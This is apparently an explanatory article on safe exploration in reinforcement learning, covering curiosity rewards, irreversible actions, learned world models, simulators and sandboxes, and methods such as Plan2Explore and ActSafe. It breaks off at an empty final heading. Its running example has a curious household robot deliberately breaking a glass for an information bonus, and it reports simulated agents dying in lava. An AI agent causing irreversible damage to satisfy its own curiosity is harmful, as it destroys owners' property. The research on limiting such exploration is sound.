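# Confining curious exploration to learned world models, simulators and sandboxes

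## Curiosity, irreversible actions and rehearsal before acting

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without the errors doing lasting harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines it as minimising the undesirable behaviour or harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process. The problem is acute for "curious" systems, which are rewarded for seeking out what they cannot yet predict. One remedy is to confine the system's experiments to a learned model of the world, a simulator, or a copy of a computer system that its operators can restore, so that it acts in the real environment later or less often.

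### Agents, rewards and returns

Most work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning to make sequences of decisions. An agent, such as the program that controls a robot, interacts with an environment. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions. For a household robot, the state might include the positions of its arm and the dishes, an action might be a small movement of one joint, and the reward might be a point for each plate in the cupboard.

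The agent aims for a high return, which is its total reward over time. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) defines the return as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the shorter route gives a higher return. The discount factor also sets how far ahead the agent looks. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds, so damage that reduces reward only much later barely affects the return.

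The agent usually starts without knowing how the environment responds to its actions. Model-free methods learn a policy directly from experience. Model-based methods first learn to predict the next state and the reward, then use those predictions to find a policy, which matters when real interactions must be kept to a minimum. Both kinds of agent have to explore by taking actions that don't currently look best but may be informative. A crude method, ε-greedy, takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε.

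### Rewards for the unfamiliar

An agent acting at random seldom finds a reward that requires a long chain of correct moves, so researchers often add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself. In a small environment, this reward can be 1/√N for a state the agent has visited N times, so new states give the largest rewards. Counting works poorly on camera images, which almost never repeat exactly, and a common substitute is prediction error. The agent predicts what it will see next and gets a larger reward when its prediction is worse. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this form of artificial curiosity to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues trained agents on a curiosity reward alone, and the agents learned to play many Atari video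 games.

The same study shows a problem with using prediction error as a reward. Burda and colleagues placed a television in a maze and had it change channel at random when the agent took an action. The agent could never learn to predict the next channel, so it kept receiving reward for its prediction errors. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the maze's reward consistently.

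The usual diagnosis separates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty, in the account that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives, is the model's ignorance due to limited data, and informative experience reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the environment itself, which experience leaves where it was. Murphy's formulas show how prediction error mixes the two. Let q(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the agent's model gives to the next state s′ after action a in state s, and let p be the true probability. The curiosity reward is −log q(s′ | s, a), and its average over outcomes is

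H(p) + KL(p‖q),

where H(p) measures the real randomness of the outcome and KL(p‖q) measures how far the agent's model is from the truth. Learning drives the second term to zero and does nothing to the first. Ideally the agent would collect only the second, but nobody can compute it directly, because that would require knowing p. Practical methods approximate it. Schmidhuber's early fix paid for errors that shrink over time, while the agent Plan2Explore, which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, introduced, pays for disagreement among several learned models.

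*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that whether data removes an uncertainty depends on where the data comes from. The proof uses a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent can gather observations in place A, where each one is a fair coin flip unrelated to the bit, but it must answer a question about place B, where the outcome equals the bit. No number of observations in A reduces the agent's uncertainty about B, but a single observation in B removes it. If a small share η of the observations comes from B, the number of samples the agent needs grows as 1/η. Confining an agent's exploration can therefore restrict it to data that doesn't reduce the uncertainty it needs to resolve.

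### Irreversible actions

A household robot might have an intrinsic reward for the unfamiliar. It has handled plates and plastic cups, and it notices a drinking glass on a high shelf. It cannot predict what will happen if it pushes the glass over the edge, so it expects a large bonus for doing so. It pushes the glass, which falls and shatters. This improves the robot's predictions about glass, but its owner has lost the glass.

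The push was an irreversible action, meaning that nobody can restore the earlier state at acceptable cost. The definition includes cost because the owner can replace a supermarket tumbler for small change but cannot replace a grandmother's crystal. The two may look much alike to the robot's camera.

Curiosity makes this case worse than ordinary clumsiness would, because the bonus is highest before the first push, when the agent knows least about the consequences. With a plain prediction-error reward, the agent may also keep breaking glasses, since each one shatters into a different pattern and the shards can keep producing reward as the television does. An agent that received a bonus only for epistemic uncertainty would stop after a few breakages, but it would still have an incentive to break the first glass. If it can't learn about glass from plastic cups, then, as in Young's example, the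 only observation that would settle the question would also destroy the object.

An intrinsic reward has no term for harm. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) illustrates this with curious agents in video games, which learn to avoid dying only because death sends them back to the start of the level, where the familiar opening screens are "boring". This can substitute for caution only if the agent can restart without lasting harm.

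Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes ergodicity, or something close to it. In an ergodic environment, an agent with a suitable policy can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without this assumption. It studies "asymptotically optimal" agents, meaning roughly that in any computable environment the agent's expected future reward approaches the best it could get from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap can satisfy this, because nothing better is available from inside the trap. To guarantee asymptotic optimality without knowing the environment beforehand, an agent has to keep trying everything. With probability 1, any given event therefore either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible. If that event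 is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, which means so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried.

The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment yields near-maximal reward forever. It concerns infinite time and gives no rate, and it covers only agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. A robot whose designers have told it that glass breaks can rule some out, so it is in a better position. Cohen and colleagues propose letting a mentor explore for the agent, which defers to the mentor less and less as it learns. Their setting also lacks restarts, which confinement provides.

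### Rehearsal, from Craik to simulated exploration

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the British psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thinking consists of trying things out on a model first. In his account, a person translates an outside process into symbols, derives further symbols by reasoning, and translates the result back into a prediction or an action. An engineer can thus find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building a series of bridges and sending trains across. Craik compared this with Kelvin's tide predictor, whose pulleys look nothing like the sea but combine oscillations in the same way, and with the model that the designers of the liner Queen Mary tested in a tank. He argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions in its head can test alternatives there and meet emergencies in a "fuller, safer, and more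 competent manner". Craik thought this let animals avoid danger without "repeated bitter experience".

In the same chapter, Craik raised the standard objection to everything described below. He wrote that a working model is an analogy and is "bound somewhere to break down" because it differs from the original, either having properties the original lacks or lacking some the original has.

Craik also left open how the organism gets its model. In current research, agents mostly learn one by acting and recording what happens. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), which quotes Craik's passage at the start, compared 24 intrinsic rewards by the quality of the models that agents built with them. Curiosity rewards were the strongest family overall. To build those models, the agents took a million steps in simulated movement tasks, or five million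 in Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting. The environments were software, so nothing broke. A robot that learned its model in a real kitchen would have to take those steps around dishes it could break.

Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, brought rehearsal into the safety literature as one of six routes to safe exploration. They start from the premise that exploring means taking actions whose consequences the agent does not understand well, and that outside a video game a bad choice may destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave. Random exploration ignores these dangers. More sophisticated strategies, which follow one exploratory plan for a long time, could do more damage, because a coherent bad plan may be more insidious than random actions. Designers can sometimes hard-code protections, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever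 it gets too near the ground, but an agent that runs a power grid could fail in too many ways to list.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that the more exploration takes place in simulation, "the less opportunity there is for catastrophe". It adds that some real-world exploration will "probably always be necessary", because a simulator cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. It suggests that the agent learn about danger in simulation and then follow a more conservative policy in reality. The paper also describes bounded exploration, which lets the agent explore freely in the real world wherever even the worst available action is recoverable or limited in its harm.

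*Go-Explore* (2019) notes that most robotics projects already begin in a simulator, because learning on a physical machine is slow and may damage it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* points out that self-driving car companies, by contrast, refine their algorithms on data from vehicles already on public roads. In the two accidents it discusses, the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding of probable cause focused more on the lack of adequate safety measures around the technology than on the technical failures themselves.

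### Four places to explore

An agent can experiment in a world model, a hand-built simulator or a sandbox. A world model is a learned predictor of what happens next, given the current state and an action. The agent can chain its predictions into an imagined rollout, a sequence of states and actions, without acting in the real environment. A hand-built simulator also computes what happens next, but from rules that people wrote, such as the equations of a physics engine. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's effects inside it. A snapshot is a saved record of an environment's full state, and rollback means restoring it. A sandbox with snapshots provides a restorable copy of a real system. It runs the actual software, such as a company's database server, and rollback can undo mistakes made there.

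| Where the agent explores | What can be undone | What the agent can learn there |
|---|---|---|
| Learned world model | Everything; an imagined rollout changes nothing outside the computer | What its past experience already implies, and where its predictions are weak; no new facts about the environment |
| Hand-built simulator | Everything inside the simulation, by resetting it | Whatever the builders put in, including rare disasters; nothing they left out |
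| Restorable copy of a real system | Everything the snapshot covers; nothing that has already left the copy, such as a sent email | How the real software behaves, faults included; not how outside people and services would respond |
| The real system | Only what a further action can repair at acceptable cost | How the real system responds, including what every model of it omits |

A world model learned from plates and plastic cups may predict that the glass will bounce. In a simulator, the glass shatters if a programmer wrote code for fracture, and otherwise it lands intact. Nobody can take a snapshot of a kitchen, so the third row is open mainly to agents that work on computers, where the equivalent of the glass might be a folder of files with no other backup. An agent can find out what really happens to the glass only by knocking it off the real shelf, which breaks it.

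### Two rival claims

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this arrangement. *Absolutist AI* (2023) calls training in a sandbox the "most straightforward solution" to safe exploration, then raises objections to it within a few lines.

The first claim is that confinement makes exploration safe by construction, even if the agent is careless, ill-intentioned or bad at predicting. If the agent's actions cannot reach the real shelf, they cannot break the real glass. Designers can then leave the agent's curiosity at full strength and even have it look for disasters. *Go-Explore* similarly proposes a collection of simulated catastrophes from which agents could learn to act more carefully in reality.

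The second claim is that confinement moves the danger of exploration to three other places: errors in the learned model, the reality gap between a simulator and the system it imitates, and effects that escape a sandbox its builders believed to be sealed. People train agents in order to use them, so a policy learned in confinement eventually acts on the real world. *Absolutist AI* holds that a gap between simulation and reality is inevitable, so some policies that succeed in simulation will fail outside it, perhaps very harmfully, and some real-world solutions will never appear in the simulation. If an agent keeps exploring after its release, its exploration can again do harm in the real world.

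## Seeking model disagreement in imagination

Plan2Explore, the disagreement-seeking agent of Sekar and colleagues, uses a learned world model to decide which experiments are worth doing. It practises exploring inside the model, where nothing can break, then acts in its environment to collect data the model lacks. Later agents have used the method in robot manipulation, video games and driving.

### How Plan2Explore works

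The agent starts with recordings of a few episodes (runs from a starting position to a reset) in which it acted at random. It then repeats six steps.

1. It encodes images. A neural network compresses each camera image, 64 by 64 pixels in the original experiments, into an embedding, which is a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. It learns latent dynamics. A recurrent network combines the embedding with a memory of earlier steps into a compact latent state, and learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. This network is the core of the world model.
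3. It trains an ensemble. Five small networks each learn to predict the next embedding from the current latent state and action. They start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so their predictions differ where data are scarce.
4. It trains an exploration policy on imagined rollouts. Starting from situations in the recordings, the world model generates sequences of future latent states. At each imagined step the agent receives an intrinsic reward equal to the spread among the five predictions, and another network estimates the rewards that lie further ahead.
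5. It executes the policy in the environment.
6. It adds the new recordings to its data and starts again.

Once the predictors have trained on data from a place where they disagreed, their predictions move closer together. The reward for going there falls, and the policy moves elsewhere. Only step 5 can cause this, because imagined rollouts contain no new observations.

Steps 1 to 6 involve no task. After exploration, a researcher supplies a reward function, such as one that rewards running speed. The agent labels its stored data with that reward and trains a new policy in imagination, without acting in the environment again.

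### Novelty before and after the visit

Earlier curiosity methods reward prediction error, which can be measured only after the agent has acted and seen the result. Sekar and colleagues call this retrospective novelty. The reward therefore teaches the agent to return to states that are no longer new. In *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018), Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez call such methods reactive and add that the agent must unlearn each bonus once the novelty wears off.

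An agent can compute the disagreement between its models without observing an action's outcome. The predictions of five models can differ for an action the agent has never taken, so the agent can work out the expected novelty in advance and plan several steps towards it.

Plan2Explore combined ideas from two earlier methods. One of them, *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019), borrowed from active learning, in which people label the examples that a committee of classifiers disagrees on most. It used the variance among five models' predictions as an intrinsic reward. In most of its experiments, though, a model-free method trained the policy on states the agent had actually visited, and the version that learned directly from those models looked only a short way ahead.

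Shyam and colleagues added planning in their agent, MAX. It builds an imaginary environment in which a randomly chosen member of the ensemble predicts each next state and the reward is the disagreement among all the members. MAX finds a policy for that environment, follows it in the real environment, and retrains the ensemble on what it observes.

One test of MAX used a chain of 50 states that an agent is unlikely to cross by acting at random. In about half of the states, the actions for left and right were swapped. MAX tried every possible transition within about 15 episodes, while two reactive methods had tried 40% of them after 60 episodes. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot controlled by MAX reached the far end in 40 episodes, by which point the reactive versions were about halfway. MAX worked from short lists of measurements, such as joint positions, and Plan2Explore extended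 the approach to camera images.

### From information gain to variance

Sekar and colleagues derive their reward from a quantity that the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 for choosing experiments. They treat the best parameters for predicting the environment as an unknown, w. The expected information gain of taking action a in state s is the amount that the next embedding, h, should reveal about w:

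I(h; w | s, a) = H(h | s, a) − H(h | w, s, a).

H stands for entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. H(h | s, a) is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will see next. H(h | w, s, a) is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the right parameters, which comes from noise in the environment. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the epistemic uncertainty.

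Each of Plan2Explore's predictors outputs a mean and assumes the same fixed amount of noise around it. The noise term is therefore a constant, and the agent only has to maximise the total. The total is largest when the predicted means lie far apart, but it has no formula that is convenient to optimise. The agent uses the variance of the means instead:

D(s, a) = (1 / (K − 1)) Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²,

where μₖ is the mean that predictor k gives, μ̄ is the average of those means, and K is the number of predictors. An embedding has many components, so the agent averages the variance over them.

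Suppose the agent flips coins, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and its five predictors have trained on many flips of one coin. For the next flip they predict 0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.50. The squared deviations from the average add up to 0.0002, and dividing by four gives a disagreement of 0.00005. The agent then picks up an odd-looking coin that it has hardly flipped, and the predictions are 0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4. These also average 0.50, but the squared deviations add up to 0.38, so the disagreement is 0.095, 1,900 times as large. A single model that predicted 0.50 for both coins would give the agent no reason to prefer the unfamiliar one.

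### Why a fair coin earns no lasting bonus

The odd-looking coin may turn out to be fair. Each predictor learns by minimising its squared error, and the best single prediction for a fair coin is 0.5, so with enough flips all five predictions converge on 0.5. If each predictor averaged its own random resample of n past flips, the disagreement would be about 0.25/n, which is 0.0025 after 100 flips and 0.000025 after 10,000. An agent rewarded with its squared prediction error would still receive 0.25 on every flip after learning to predict 0.5, because each outcome is either 0 or 1.

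Pathak and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits, in which a 0 always led to another 0 and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward based on prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, however much data the model had seen, while disagreement fell almost to zero for both. They also repeated the maze test with the noisy television. Agents with the two rewards learned about equally well without the television, but the disagreement agent did better with it.

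Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) proved in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* the general result that an information-gain bonus converges to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about how its environment behaves. Disagreement among five neural networks only approximates information gain, because the networks can agree and still be wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that disagreement in this kind of world model can miss errors that build up over long rollouts.

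Assuming a fixed noise level is a further simplification. Sekar and colleagues note that where the real noise varies from place to place, their bonus measures information about the mean outcome. An agent that already knew the mean would therefore earn little bonus for learning how widely outcomes vary around it, even if they included a rare disaster.

MAX keeps the noise term. Its predictors output whole probability distributions, and its reward is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. For the familiar coin, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and each individual prediction has nearly the same, so the reward is about 0.0001 bits. For the odd-looking coin, the average prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, but the individual predictions average only 0.75 bits, so the reward is 0.25 bits.

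The computing time an ensemble takes depends on what the agent copies. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, object that disagreement methods have to train and query several world models. Plan2Explore has one world model and five small one-step predictors, which its designers say add little computation. Instead of an ensemble, Bhaskara and Wang train a second network, a critic, to estimate how much prediction error will remain after learning, and subtract that estimate from the current error. They tested their method in a small grid world and did not compare it with an ensemble.

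*EpicWorldModel* (2026) draws several samples from one stochastic world model and treats them as the ensemble. This takes less compute than using several models, but it weakens the protection against noise, because even a perfect stochastic model of a fair coin would keep producing both heads and tails, and its samples would continue to disagree. The paper describes the measure as a practical bonus rather than an estimate of entropy.

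### The bonus and the drinking glass

Rewarding disagreement solves the noisy-television problem, but it does not discourage the household robot from pushing the drinking glass off the high shelf. The robot's predictors might disagree as much about how far an unfamiliar rubber ball will roll as about whether the glass will break, and pushing either object would then earn the same bonus. D(s, a) depends only on how far apart the predictions are, not on whether anyone could restore the earlier state.

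Planning may even make the agent break things sooner. A reactive agent has to knock a glass down by chance before it gets any reward for it. A Plan2Explore agent can find the disagreement in imagination, rehearse the reach to the shelf, and go straight there. The search for a good experiment stays inside the world model, but the experiment takes place in the real environment, where it can do harm unless designers limit what the agent may execute. Computing the bonus beforehand does at least let them check the plan before the robot moves.

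### The original experiments

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that an agent has to balance, swing or walk. The agent saw only camera images, and each experiment used three random seeds. They compared it with Dreamer, which has the same kind of world model but received the task reward throughout, and with agents that explored at random or sought prediction error. The agent that sought prediction error needed an extra network to estimate it, because prediction error is unavailable inside an imagined rollout.

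In one kind of test, the agents explored for 3.5 million steps and then attempted each task without practising it. In the other, they explored for one million steps and then practised each of eight tasks for 150,000 steps. The table gives average returns, out of a maximum of 1,000 per episode.

| Agent | 20 tasks, no practice | 8 tasks, some practice |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, with task reward throughout | 695 | 700 |
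| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
| Prediction-error curiosity | 489 | 538 |
| Disagreement without long-range planning | not run on all tasks | 259 |
| MAX, adapted to images | not run on all tasks | 210 |
| Random actions | 342 | 155 |

Sekar and colleagues write that Plan2Explore "almost matches" the rewarded agent, Dreamer. Without practice, Plan2Explore averaged 81% of Dreamer's score, but results varied widely by task. It beat Dreamer 433 to 337 at making a one-legged robot hop, but lost 183 to 921 at making a four-legged robot walk. It beat prediction-error curiosity on 12 of the 20 tasks, but even random exploration beat it on four.

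The clearest evidence that planning helps comes from the agent that sought disagreement, as Plan2Explore does, but could plan only one step beyond its stored experience. It scored 259, while Plan2Explore scored 644. MAX's low score is weaker evidence because Sekar and colleagues had to adapt MAX to images themselves.

The data Plan2Explore collected without a task could also be reused for different tasks. Its world model supported making a two-legged "cheetah" run forwards, run backwards and flip in either direction. A Dreamer agent trained only to run forwards did no better than random exploration on the other three movements.

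Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021) use that breadth in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*. Their agent, LEXA, has one policy that seeks disagreement and another that practises reaching the situations the first has found. After training, a person shows LEXA a picture of a desired result, such as an open cabinet, and the second policy tries to produce it. The team tested LEXA on 40 such pictures, including some from a simulated kitchen where a robot arm had to move a kettle, a light switch and a cabinet door in one attempt.

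### Comparisons with other intrinsic rewards

Plan2Explore scores each imagined step separately, so a rollout can collect the full bonus several times for the same gap in the agent's knowledge. MAX has a similar fault, and on the chain it sometimes planned to loop between two uncertain states. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by subtracting from each step's disagreement the part that earlier steps in the rollout already account for. In one set of randomly generated rooms, its agent completed about ten times as many episodes as Plan2Explore.

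Joseph and colleagues also added a noisy television to three of their grid-world tasks. The success rate of every method without an ensemble fell to near zero, while CIG and Plan2Explore continued to succeed.

Keller and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, building their 24 intrinsic objectives into one agent. They followed the Plan2Explore method, with the newer DreamerV3 as the world model. Nine objectives rewarded some form of curiosity, including prediction error and disagreement. Four rewarded reaching rarely visited states, and 11 rewarded behaviour with clearly distinguishable outcomes. The objectives influenced the world model only through the data they led the agent to collect. The team then trained task policies in imagination and compared their returns with those of an agent that had received the task reward from the start.

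On 25 movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with joint measurements instead of images, many of the objectives matched the rewarded agent. Disagreement, CIG and Never Give Up were among the best. Never Give Up multiplies a bonus for states new in the current episode by a bonus for states new in the agent's whole life.

The results were much weaker in Craftax, which requires long sequences of gathering and crafting. The best objective reached 51% of the rewarded agent's return, and many objectives outside the curiosity family did no better than random exploration. Plain prediction error did especially well. Keller and colleagues suggest that a simpler learning signal can work when the environment and features are richer.

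That result shows that avoiding noise is only part of good exploration, but prediction error still fails when the agent can find a source of endless noise. Joseph and colleagues deliberately put such a source into their tasks, whereas Keller and colleagues used standard environments. In a separate summary of how quickly agents adapted to new tasks across nine settings, disagreement improved on learning from scratch by 19.8% of the rewarded agent's return, and plain prediction error by 17.7%. The improvement from the more elaborate CIG was 10.7%, so its advantage over Plan2Explore did not hold in this comparison.

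Memory seems to matter more in Craftax. After 500,000 steps of practice, an agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. The second agent would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

More training in imagination did not always help either. In Craftax, raising the number of imagined policy updates from 50,000 to 500,000 did not improve the agents' performance further before practice and made them markedly worse at adapting afterwards. Keller and colleagues suspect that the model represents familiar situations well but the steps needed for further progress poorly, so long training commits the policy to what the agent already knows.

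### Disagreement on the road

*InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) applied the method to driving, where a failed experiment can do obvious harm. The agent learned in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a DreamerV3 world model and an ensemble of eight predictors. It drove around one small town for 500,000 steps, or almost 14 hours at ten steps a second, with the predictors' disagreement as its only reward. It could steer, accelerate or coast, but not brake.

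The researchers then froze the exploration policy and tested it on four fixed routes in that town and four in a town it had never seen. A drive counted as a success if the car finished the route without hitting anything, crossing a lane marking, leaving the road or driving the wrong way. They compared the policy with agents that had explored by seeking out two kinds of prediction error.

| Reward during exploration | Success in the familiar town | Success in the new town |
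|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| Error in predicting the output of a fixed random network | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| Error in predicting learned features of the next state | 62.6% | 48.6% |

A likely reason the policy drives this well, despite being built to seek uncertainty, is that a crash ended the episode and cut off the supply of new disagreement. This gave the agent an incentive to stay on the road. Video-game agents similarly avoid dying because death returns them to a familiar screen. The driving agent would have no such reason to avoid damage that let the drive continue.

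Khanzada and Kwon next gave the agent 10,000 steps of practice with a reward that penalised collisions. Its success rate rose to 96.4% in the familiar town and 94.8% in the new one. An agent trained on the collision-avoidance reward for all 510,000 steps reached 92.1% and 88.4%. On lane following, the rewarded agent did better in the familiar town (100% against 97.6%) and worse in the new one (89.0% against 93.7%). A model learned through curiosity in one simulated town can therefore help a car avoid collisions in another, although both towns belong to the same simulator.

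### What the studies counted

Shyam and colleagues counted the transitions that MAX had tried and measured the share of the maze it had visited. Sekar and colleagues and Keller and colleagues measured returns on later tasks. None of them reported the damage an agent did while exploring. In most of their environments there was little to damage, since an agent such as a simulated walker could fall over and then get up or start again.

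Only Pathak and colleagues also used a physical robot arm, with three objects on a table in front of it. After 700 interactions, the disagreement policy touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy that used prediction error. A person put out new objects when none remained in front of the arm, or after 100 interactions. The paper gives no figure for objects dropped or broken.

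InDRiVE's collision figures all come from the tests after exploration. During the 500,000 steps of exploration, each collision ended the episode and the simulator put the car back on the road at a random point. Khanzada and Kwon do not report how often that happened, although CARLA had to detect every collision to end the episode.

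## Gathering new evidence in the real world under a safety limit

Only step 5 of the Plan2Explore loop, where the agent acts in its environment, can produce new data or cause damage. Research on safe exploration aims to limit what the agent may do in this step while leaving it enough freedom to learn.

### Why imagination adds no evidence

Let f stand for the true dynamics of the environment, D for the agent's recordings and R for its imagined rollouts. The agent computes its world model from D and from assumptions its designers built in, then computes R from the model and some random numbers. Information about f can reach R only through D, so

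P(f | D, R) = P(f | D).

Anyone who already has the recordings should therefore hold the same beliefs about the environment after a million imagined rollouts as before them.

Imagination can still reveal consequences that the agent had not worked out. If one recording shows how far the household robot's arm extends and another shows where the drinking glass stands, a rollout can combine them to show that the arm reaches the glass, which the recordings already implied. But if the robot has only ever dropped plastic cups, its recordings do not imply what happens when a glass hits the floor. If its model predicts that the glass will bounce, imagining more pushes will only repeat that prediction.

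A Gaussian process makes the point in numbers. This statistical model gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every pair of state and action, and treats similar pairs as likely to have similar outcomes. In the formula that As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, use for it, the uncertainty depends only on transitions the agent has really made. With a single recorded transition x₁, the variance at another point x is

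σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ_ε²),

where k measures similarity and σ_ε² is the variance of the noise. Suppose each point has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other, and the noise variance is 0.01. The variance at x is then about 0.75. Imagined visits to x do not enter the formula, so the variance stays at 0.75 however many there are, whereas one real visit cuts it to about 0.01. If an agent treated its rollouts as recordings, its predictors would converge on their own guesses, and their disagreement would shrink although the agent had learned nothing.

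An agent that never acts during training can learn only what it can infer from its recordings. A curious agent has to act where its predictors disagree most, but its predictions of harm are least reliable there because they come from the same model.

An agent that checks each plan in imagination first still has to learn which states are unsafe. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to avoid actions that lead to unsafe states in imagined rollouts. To learn what those states look like, the agent first takes 30,000 random steps in the environment. Its training data keep a balance between safe and unsafe states, so it must have visited some unsafe ones. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes the fundamental obstacle of the field as how to learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. Every method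 has to get round this with some assumption, such as an action known to be safe or a mentor who can answer questions.

### Curiosity beside lava

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) measured the harm curiosity does when some states are fatal. Its agents explored a small grid with walls, lava and slippery ice. Touching lava killed the agent and ended the episode. On ice, the agent could not control where it ended up. The agent started in a corner and had to pass a bottleneck of walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid. It could then reach a larger area by a short cut across the ice or by a longer, more reliable route.

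The researchers compared rewards for novelty, for information gain and for empowerment. Empowerment measures an agent's control over its next state, as the largest amount of information that its choice of action can carry about that state. If the agent has three actions that lead to three different squares, its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, but if all three lead to the same random mixture of squares, it is zero. Two further agents received combined rewards, one the sum of information gain and empowerment and the other their product.

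A simple agent that stored its model as a table of counts explored for 10,000 steps in each of five runs. When rewarded only for information gain, it discovered the most states but often died, because it kept returning to the ice to improve its predictions there and slid into the lava. When rewarded only for empowerment, it stayed where it started and never died. When rewarded for the sum of the two, it explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death than with either reward alone.

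The information-gain bonus faded too slowly as the agent learned how slippery the ice was, and this delay caused extra deaths. A second agent, built on the DreamerV3 world model, explored for a million steps. Empowerment again kept this agent from passing the bottleneck, and combining the rewards helped less than it had for the simple agent.

These deaths mattered little because the agent restarted after each one. But the combined reward sets no limit on them. It adds a preference for control to a preference for information, so a large enough bonus on the far side of the lava can still outweigh the risk. To rule that out, designers have to make safety a separate condition instead of part of the sum.

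### How ActSafe chooses an experiment

The usual way to do so is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the environment returns two numbers at each step, a reward and a safety cost. The cost might be 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. The agent may use only policies that keep the expected total cost of an episode within a cost budget d:

J_c(π, f) = E[Σ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d,

where π is the policy, f the dynamics and c the cost. The agent does not know f, so it cannot compute J_c. ActSafe, the algorithm of As and colleagues, deals with this in five steps.

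1. It forms a set of plausible models. After each episode it keeps every possible dynamics function whose predictions lie within a certain number of standard deviations of its best estimate everywhere. A function that falls outside the band after any episode is out for good.
2. It makes a pessimistic cost estimate for each policy, which is the highest expected cost that any plausible model gives.
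3. It collects the policies it can show to be safe, meaning that even this pessimistic estimate justifies a cost within the budget.
4. From that safe set it picks the policy expected to pass through the most epistemic uncertainty, and executes it.
5. It adds the new recordings to its data and repeats the process for a fixed number of episodes. Then it switches to the task reward, with the same pessimistic limit still in force.

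Suppose the household robot's safety limit is 0.1 broken objects per episode. Three models can represent the infinite set of plausible ones.

| Policy | Expected cost under models A, B and C | Average | Worst case | Uncertainty along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plastic cup | 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Roll an unfamiliar ball | 0, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Push the glass on the high shelf | 0, 0.04, 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 9 |

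An agent driven only by curiosity would push the glass, and so would one that checked the average cost, since 0.08 is within the budget. ActSafe excludes the glass because model C predicts a cost of 0.20, and it rolls the ball, the more informative of the two remaining experiments. Plan2Explore uses uncertainty only as a reward for exploring, while ActSafe also treats it as a sign that the cost may be high, which lets it distinguish the ball from the glass even though both are uncertain.

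The safe set grows as the agent learns. If rolling the ball produces evidence against model C, the worst-case cost of other policies falls and some of them come within the budget. In the version that the researchers analyse mathematically, a new policy π joins the set if it resembles a policy π′ that is already in it:

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where P is the pessimistic cost and D is an upper bound on how much the costs of the two policies can differ. If sliding a cup gently has a pessimistic cost of 0.02, a slightly harder push with D = 0.05 qualifies, because the sum is 0.07. A much harder one with D = 0.10 does not.

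The early phase without a task reward helps expand the safe set. The best policy for the task may lie outside the initial set, and an agent that pursued only the reward would have no incentive to gather the data needed to add that policy to it.

### What the guarantee rests on

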